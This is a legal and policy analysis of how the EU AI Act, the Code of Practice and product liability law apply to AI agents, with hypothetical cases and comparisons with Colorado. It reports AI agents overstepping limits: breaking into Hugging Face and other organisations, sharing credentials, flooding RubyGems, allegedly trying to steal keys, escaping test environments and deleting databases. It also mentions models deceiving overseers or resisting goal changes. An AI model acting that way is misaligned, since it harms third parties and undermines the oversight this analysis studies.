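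This rule would determine who has to prevent and investigate failures. Liability law would separately determine whether the software company could recover compensation from the checking company. Lawmakers would also have to stop companies from using a subsidiary with no money or staff as the lead operator.

The main drawback would be less choice. A software company that is responsible for every helper agent will probably approve a short list of well-known firms, or build the helpers itself. A small company with a better checking agent could find it hard to get onto that list.

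## Duties on model makers and the powers of the EU AI Office

A company that vets every helper its agent uses can still do little about a flaw in the language model behind them. The AI Act addresses such flaws through separate duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. These duties apply regardless of what customers use a model for, so they can cover the model behind a code-deploying agent even though the agent itself is not high-risk.

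The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order changes or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026).

### Which models have systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

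The European Commission writes that one of these criteria, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools, "can be decisive" for designation. A fairly small model could therefore come under the rules if it can work alone for hours and operate a web browser.

The systemic-risk rules are aimed at capable models, which are not always the ones most likely to cause accidents. In the *Boiling the Frog* experiments, a small, cheap model made unsafe changes to files most often. A company could build thousands of agents on such a model without the model's provider having any systemic-risk duties.

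### What the provider has to do

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attacks.

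A systemic risk is one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples.

The systemic-risk duties on model providers cover some damage to third-party systems that the high-risk rules miss. The provider of a leading model has to consider whether its model could carry out large cyberattacks, while the provider of a recruitment agent has to plan for harm to another company's website only if people could suffer as a result. Smaller accidents fall outside both sets of rules. If a coding agent deletes one customer's database by mistake, the loss may ruin the customer but is unlikely to count as systemic.

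### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to show compliance in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, whereas the Act does little to address malicious use of agents.

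Loss of control is one of the risks that every signatory must analyse. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because the model deceives them or resists changes to its goals. Signatories have to consider how well the model can act and plan by itself, which tools it can access and how closely people supervise it. They should also test the model with tools and surrounding software like those it will have when deployed, which is sensible because the surrounding software made a large difference in the experiments with OpenAI's Codex.

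The Code also treats interaction with other AI models and systems as a source of risk. Its examples of safeguards include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify agents, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, but a signatory can choose other measures.

A provider can monitor interactions between agents best when all the agents are its own. OpenAI could have watched the message boards where its agents shared credentials, because the agents ran on its network. In the online shop example, the shop's agent and the host's agent may run on models from competing companies, and neither company would see both sides of the conversation.

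Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is adequate. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which shows why these requirements matter.

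### Reporting incidents, and the missing RubyGems report

Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat them as admissions of wrongdoing. The Code adds deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

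OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required this report, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Near misses are one likely gap, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. A week before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had disabled a package server inside the company. That outage was a useful warning, but it probably did not qualify as a serious incident.

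OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September). The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company. Outside researchers had made the incident public a week earlier.

Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required the report, but Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

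The maintainers lost several days to the flood of packages and the closure of sign-ups, but that may not amount to serious harm to property. The attempt to steal users' keys is a stronger reason to report because, if the researchers are right about it, it looks like the kind of cyberattack that must be reported within five days under the Code. OpenAI's uncertainty is a poor reason not to report, because the company can state in a first report what it does not yet know.

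Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office, but according to a headline in The Next Web, the company did file a report. OpenAI may have filed it late. Euractiv infers from the company's choices that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI for more information, but press accounts link that request to the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission may also be able to pursue OpenAI for not reporting the RubyGems packages. The packages appeared before the Commission's powers to fine began on 2 August 2026, but if OpenAI had a duty to report them, it was still in breach in September.

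### What the AI Office can do

Officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The table lists these powers and their reported use by early December 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers from a provider | Requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers |
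| Model access | Test a model, if necessary with outside experts | Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model, before the power took effect |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to reduce a risk | None in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end a model's availability in the EU | None in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases |

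The fine limits come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider can also be fined just for obstructing an investigation. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that obstruction includes refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

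A draft regulation on evaluations would let the Commission require providers to switch off logs that could track its tests of their models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supports this because a provider could otherwise watch the tests and adapt its model's behaviour.

The AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans for an agent whose maker also made the underlying model, but national authorities enforce them for most agents built on another company's model. If such an agent causes damage, the AI Office may have to investigate the model while a national authority investigates the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay action.

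### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In early September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first information requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. It did not send requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

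Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that had broken into three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One issue was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

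Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings, which could follow in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not yet used the strongest of them in these cases.

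### Does the Act reach a model that was never on the market?

The companies' main defence is likely to be that their models were still in testing. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. Only one of the two models in the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the other, an internal research model, had the broader confirmed role.

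The Commission argues for a wide reading. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks over "the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. This makes sense for a model that later goes on sale, because some dangers arise before the first customer uses it, but it is less convincing for a model the company never intends to sell.

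A Commission official defended a narrower position in comments to Euronews, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

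Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, the researcher who calls the Act product legislation, sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models in testing, and says using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

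The Act's wording favours Scannell on the narrow point. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into a server is not supplying anything. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as one.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI already had the duties of a provider because it sold that model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission considers these duties to cover all later development and use. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test, which lacked some safeguards, was a separate research project. But if that reply succeeded, a company could avoid its duties by removing a model's safeguards and calling the result research.

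If OpenAI developed the research model from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model with one lifecycle. If the research model came from a new run, the Commission would need another argument.

Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU (Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*). An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's products might qualify. A cybersecurity test is a weaker case, although the Commission could point out that the agents exposed some private data.

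Lawyers had debated whether the Act covers internal use before the incidents. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four readings that would bring internally used models under the Act. It also considers objections, including the separate exemption for models developed solely for scientific research. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house.

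The Act probably applies to OpenAI's handling of Sol, but it is doubtful that it applies to the research model. The Commission may be able to avoid part of this problem by investigating the company's risk management as a whole. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI could challenge that theory in court.

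Even if the Act applies, withdrawal and recall have little effect on a model that has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He thinks the more important question is which powers can prevent further incidents, and suggests restricting models' internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

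### Are the existing rules enough?

The Commission maintains that it has everything it needs. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act in the European Parliament, supports it on the question of powers. He told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall dangerous models, but he thinks the Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

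The AI Office has a small staff for its task. In June 2026 it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The office depends heavily on what companies report, and even OpenAI, with full access to its own logs, needed a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

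Providers' duties would remain unclear even if the AI Office had more staff. The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but does not say how much risk is acceptable, and the Code lets each signatory set its own criteria. This flexibility is useful because safety methods change quickly, but it makes it hard for the AI Office to prove a breach when a company has followed its own weak plan. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they can demand. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that so much discretion for industry could weaken the limits on agents.

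Another criticism, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss dangers that arise only when people use agents in real settings. In the online shop example, the prescription disappeared because of how the actions of the shop's, host's and pharmacy's agents combined. This could happen even if all three agents ran on models that had passed every test.

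Duties on model makers help when many agents share a model, because one flaw can affect thousands of agents at once and the model's provider can correct it for all of them. But whether a fault spreads between agents also depends on how closely companies have connected them, which the provider does not control. The expert panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but if the danger lies in the connections between ordinary agents, there may be no model provider that the AI Office can order to remove it.

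## Who is liable when an agent causes damage

If the Commission fines a model maker for breaking the AI Act, the money goes to public funds, not to the people the model harmed. Liability law decides whether victims can make someone else pay for their losses. The maintainers who spent days cleaning up the RubyGems registry would need a liability claim to recover anything, whatever the AI Office decides about OpenAI's missing report.

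A company can break the AI Act without harming anybody, for example by not registering a high-risk system. An agent can also ruin a business even if its maker and user follow the Act, because most agents that act on other systems are not high-risk.

Victims in the EU can sue the maker of a defective product, sue somebody whose carelessness caused the harm, or rely on a contract. EU law largely harmonises only the claim against the maker. National law governs most of the rest, so the same accident can lead to different legal outcomes in France and Germany.

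### When an agent is a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. Under it, a manufacturer has to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every care. Nannini and colleagues list the Directive among the laws that apply to companies selling agents.

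*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old directive. The new directive counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers an agent offered purely as a web service, which may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for it.

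A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ordering the wrong paper makes an agent a poor product, but does not by itself make it unsafe. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, which other products it will connect to, and whether it can learn after sale.

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. An agent's maker can therefore hardly defend itself by arguing that the agent's deletion of data was unpredictable. Warnings in the manual do not make an unsafe agent safe. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so victims cannot win just by showing that a newer model makes fewer mistakes.

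### Who can be sued, and for which losses

The main defendant is the manufacturer, and some companies may count as manufacturers without expecting to. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, writes that a business does not become a manufacturer just by using software internally. That is right for his example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but less certain for a company that builds its own agent, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

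The maker of a defective component is also liable. A language model built into an agent would probably count as a component, so a victim could sue both the model's maker and the agent's maker. The model's maker could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design, for instance in the tools the agent's maker gave the model. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

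Liability is less clear when one agent delegates work to another. A manufacturer is responsible for a component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. According to the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible, or not forbidding it, does not count as allowing it. If a recruitment agent finds a background-check agent online, the recruitment agent's maker could argue that the other agent was never part of its product. The victim could reply that designing an agent to choose which other agents it uses goes beyond making a connection possible, and that an agent that uses any other agent it finds is itself defective.

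Only natural persons can claim, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

The rules for property and data differ slightly. If an agent destroys a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family photos, the owner can claim for the laptop, but they cannot claim for a file the agent deletes if they use it even partly for work. They also cannot claim for a file they can restore from a backup at no cost, because there is no loss to compensate.

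The Directive does not create liability for discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or damage to property. The candidate whom a background-check agent confused with a fraudster would therefore have no claim under it for the job she lost. Lost wages do count if they result from an injury.

### Proof and defences

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once the victim shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The European Parliament and Council expect this evidence to include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose.

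The disclosure rules do not cover evidence held by third parties, which national law governs. This limit matters for agents because the most useful logs may belong to the customer that ran the agent or to another company in the chain.

The court must presume that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of damage;
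- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

The presumption about safety requirements connects liability with regulation. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. From December 2027, the presumption could help the victim of a high-risk agent that keeps no logs, but not the victim of an ordinary code-deploying agent, which has no logging duty under the AI Act.

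The court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect probably arose afterwards. The second defence will rarely help an agent's manufacturer, which remains liable for defects that arise through software under its control, and it has control as long as it can supply updates. The victim therefore need not prove when the agent's behaviour changed, which makes runtime drift less of a problem here than in a conformity assessment.

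Makers of agents may have more success with the "development risk" defence, which applies if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A maker could argue that no test would have revealed a particular failure. A court might answer that everyone in the industry knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict when.

If several companies are liable, the victim can demand full compensation from any of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the victim receives, but the victim's own carelessness can. Victims normally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to sue expires ten years after the product went on the market.

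### Which countries have changed their law

Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December as the second date, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction has since made it one day earlier.

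In August 2026, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had prepared draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since finished. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that the Bundestag passed its law in October, and Januschewsky reports that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November, but with a proposed start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

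If a country is late in transposing the Directive into national law, a victim there normally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Courts in that country will have to apply the old national law, interpreting it as far as they can in line with the Directive.

The new national laws also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions in complex cases. The firm notes that the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the threshold for these presumptions, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

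An agent that went on the market before the deadline stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified. According to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification, so an old agent could come under the new rules without anybody releasing a new version.

### One deleted database and four victims

Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent asks a timber supplier's agent to remove some cancelled orders. The supplier licenses its agent from a software company and keeps its orders with a database company that also serves many other small businesses. The supplier's agent deletes the whole database.

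The database company spends €80,000 rebuilding it. An online shop loses €40,000 in profit while its site is down. A clinic cannot see its bookings, cancels two days of appointments and loses €15,000. One of its patients was due to have her blood-thinning medicine adjusted. She has to wait two weeks, and in that time she has a stroke that costs her €60,000 in treatment and lost income.

**The patient** is the only one of the four who can use product liability law. The supplier did not make the agent, so she would sue the software company that did. She could argue that deleting an entire database in response to a routine request is an obvious malfunction. The company might reply that the furniture maker's agent worded the request badly, but another party's mistake would not reduce the company's liability if its own agent was defective.

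Causation is harder to prove. A stroke is not typical damage from an agent that deletes data, so the court would not presume causation on that ground. Suppose patients like her have a 10% risk of a stroke if the appointment is two weeks late and a 4% risk if it is on time. Six out of ten strokes among the delayed patients would be due to the delay, and hers probably was too. If the risk with an on-time appointment were 7% instead, only three out of ten would be due to the delay, and her claim would probably fail.

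The relaxed standard of proof for complex cases may not help either, because the difficulty is as much about medicine as about AI. The company could also argue that she is an indirect victim, since its agent damaged someone else's data and not her property. The European Parliament and Council leave compensation for indirect victims to national law. They define these victims as people who suffer because of a direct victim's damage, which more naturally describes the family of someone who has died.

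Her strongest negligence claim is probably against the clinic, which knew that some patients could not safely wait. She would have to show that a careful clinic would have kept a separate list of urgent cases. She may also have a contract claim on similar grounds. Suing the supplier for negligence would be harder, because a timber company could hardly foresee that its order system might endanger a patient.

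**The online shop** cannot claim under product liability law because it is a company. Even if its owner were a sole trader, they could not claim, because the data was used for business and lost sales are pure economic loss.

Negligence law often excludes such losses as well. In the English case of *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The court compensated the factory for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the work it could not do while the power was off. German courts treat cut cables similarly. French law has no general rule against compensating pure economic loss, so the shop would have a better chance there, though it would still have to prove somebody was at fault.

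The shop does have a contract with the database company. If it pays €50 a month and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees, it would recover at most €600 of its €40,000 loss.

**The clinic** is in the same position as the shop. If its contract has the same terms, the two businesses bear €53,800 of their combined €55,000 loss. The clinic may also have to compensate the patient. If it and the software company were both liable for her injury, the clinic could then try to recover that money from the company.

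**The database company** can show from its logs that the command used the supplier's access key. If its terms make customers responsible for everything done with their keys, it has a good contract claim against the supplier. The supplier would reply that no customer's key should have been able to delete other customers' data, and a court might reduce the compensation for that reason.

A negligence claim would depend partly on whether deleted data count as damaged property, and national laws differ on this. Sveriges riksdag describes losses from deleted or corrupted data as pure economic loss. The new Swedish law makes special provision for such losses, but the provision follows the Directive, so it would not help a company.

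| Victim | Loss | Product liability | Negligence | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | €60,000 | Possible, if she proves causation | Possible against the clinic | Possible against the clinic |
| Online shop | €40,000 | No | Unlikely in Germany, possible in France | €600 |
| Clinic | €15,000 | No | As for the shop | €600 |
| Database company | €80,000 | No | Depends on how national law treats data | Good claim against the supplier |

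The furniture maker, whose agent started the chain, would probably pay nothing, because it made an ordinary request and only the supplier has a contract with it.

### How contracts move losses

The Directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, but they can still shift most other losses by contract.

JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). ActuIA contrasts this with the Directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money. So if an agent sends €5,000 to the wrong account, the customer cannot use product liability law to recover the money from the agent's maker either.

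The bank has a reasonable argument, because it did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell it apart from the customer. But the customer can rarely judge how reliable the agent is. The agent's maker is in the best position to prevent the mistake, and a warning from the bank gives the maker no additional reason to do so. In the EU, payment law also limits how much customers lose through payments they did not authorise. Courts would have to decide whether a payment by the customer's own agent counts as unauthorised.

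Companies can also agree among themselves who ultimately pays. A larger manufacturer can waive its right to recover money from a small software firm if the firm's component is defective. The injured person can still sue either company. The waiver makes it easier for small firms to supply parts of agents, but the larger company then pays for a fault it may not have been able to find.

Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who supplies security updates and who must provide information if somebody sues. This is sensible for companies that know their suppliers. But the furniture maker's agent could deal with a new supplier's agent every day, and the database company's other customers have no contract with the furniture maker or the supplier.

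### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would also have covered claims by businesses.

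The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents revived the debate. In Parliament on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

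Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, opposed new rules, saying that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that parts of it do not apply yet.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's Virkkunen also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so even perfect enforcement would leave the shop and the patient no better off. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new product liability rules to an agent.

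Van Sparrentak's point about testing exposes a gap in liability. OpenAI never sold the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If it also never put the model into service in the EU, it would have a defence under the Product Liability Directive. Hugging Face could not use the Directive in any case, because it is a company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of Parliament think people and European businesses lack protection when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

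Reviving the old proposal would still leave gaps. It would have made it easier to link fault to damage but left national law to decide which losses qualify for compensation. The online shop would still have had no negligence claim in Germany. The supplier's agent was not high-risk, so the special disclosure rules would not have applied to it.

### Proposals for new liability rules

**Strict liability for operators** would make whoever runs an agent pay for the damage it causes, even if they were not at fault. Many countries have such a rule for the keepers of cars, and the European Parliament asked for one for high-risk AI in 2020. In the database case, the supplier would have to pay even if nobody proved that it had set the agent's permissions carelessly. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the furniture maker, which also ran an agent, should pay part of the damages.

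That bill could be too large for the supplier to pay. If the database served 5,000 businesses and each lost €10,000, the supplier would owe €50 million for one command issued by software it did not write. A cap on liability would keep the rule affordable but leave the victims with much of the loss. Lawmakers could instead limit strict liability to injury and property damage, but then the shop would again receive nothing.

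**Employer-style liability** would treat an agent's acts like those of an employee. An employer usually has to pay if an employee negligently harms somebody while working. Gardhouse and colleagues cite several scholars who have explored this comparison, including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis. This approach is appealing because a company could not avoid liability by replacing a clerk with an agent.

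Comparing an agent to an employee has a weak point, because an employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee committed, and software has no duties to breach. A court could ask whether a careful clerk would have deleted the database. That test would work well in this case, but less well for an agent that makes thousands of small changes an hour, since no clerk does comparable work. German law also lets employers escape liability by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully, and a company that bought a well-reviewed agent might use the same defence.

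**Liability by share of control** would divide the loss according to how much each company could have done to prevent it. A court might assign 50% of the patient's €60,000 loss to the software company, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the database company. This is fair to the companies, but the patient bears the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. If the software company had no money, she would lose €30,000, whereas joint liability would let her collect the full amount from either of the others.

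Calculating the shares would also require logs from every company in the chain. The Product Liability Directive spares the victim both problems by letting the companies argue about shares after she has been paid. Lawmakers could use the same order for negligence claims.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that somebody can pay for the damage. Insurers could also charge less for agents with narrow permissions and tested backups, which would give companies a reason to adopt these safeguards. The law firm Reed Smith already advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

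Insurance works best when claims are independent, but agents that share a model may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the remaining year. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying €1 billion in one year. Insurers also don't know the failure rates they would need to set prices.

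**Legal identity for agents** would let a victim sue the agent itself, which would have its own assets or insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots. Legal identity could help when nobody can find the person behind an agent, as in Scott Shambaugh's case.

If an agent were itself liable, it could pay victims only with the money somebody had given it. A company could register an agent with €1,000, let it manage valuable systems and leave victims with only the €1,000 to collect. Somebody can also copy an agent many times or delete it after an accident, which makes it hard to tell which agent owes the money. Registered agent identifiers would give victims most of the benefit of legal personhood without creating a new legal person that companies could use to avoid liability.

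### What ordinary law can already do

Courts may not need a special rule for every new technology. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and judges can decide that a careful company does not let an agent delete live data without approval or a working backup, even if the law does not define an AI agent. Negligence law can also apply to agents in testing, to private individuals and to companies that the AI Act does not cover.

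The law of agency, which covers one person acting for another, can also adapt. Software cannot legally be an agent because it is not a person, but a court can treat its messages as those of the company using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the furniture maker's agent ordered 1,000 planks too many, a court could similarly hold the company to the order, unless the supplier should have noticed the mistake.

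This approach works best when one company was clearly careless and the logs are available. It helps victims less when they cannot find out what happened. The patient does not know which agent deleted the bookings, and under ordinary negligence law she often cannot get another company's records until she can name a defendant.

Litigation is also slow and expensive. If a lawsuit costs €30,000 and has a 50% chance of recovering the shop's €40,000, the shop can expect to lose €10,000 by suing, even if it never has to pay the other side's costs. Few such cases would reach a court, so judges would have few opportunities to develop the law. Judges would also have good reason to hesitate before dropping the limits on pure economic loss for agents alone, because the same limits protect a builder who cuts a power cable.

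## How other countries regulate agents

Companies outside the EU also run agents that can delete other people's databases, and their duties to prevent this depend on what each jurisdiction regulates. Colorado and California regulate automated decisions about people, while Singapore has guidance for any organisation that deploys an agent. UK and US federal regulators mostly rely on general laws that apply whatever technology a company uses.

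The timber supplier's agent from the earlier example is a useful test case. It deleted a database that many small businesses shared, which took down an online shop and a clinic's booking system, but it made no decision about any person.

### Colorado and California: decisions about a person

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which placed duties on "high-risk" systems, as the EU's AI Act does. The law will never take effect, because the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

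Colorado's AI law covers technology that processes personal data and that a company uses to "materially influence" a "consequential decision", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* includes decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. The National Law Review describes material influence as playing a meaningful role in the decision, so the law probably still covers a tool when an employee signs off at the end.

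Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law. If a bank's agent scores a loan application and the bank refuses the loan, the new law requires the bank to disclose that it uses such technology, explain the refusal, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer a meaningful human review. The bank must also keep records, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Lawmakers dropped the broad requirements on risk management and impact assessments. They also removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The bank therefore has fewer duties to prevent a bad decision than under the 2024 law.

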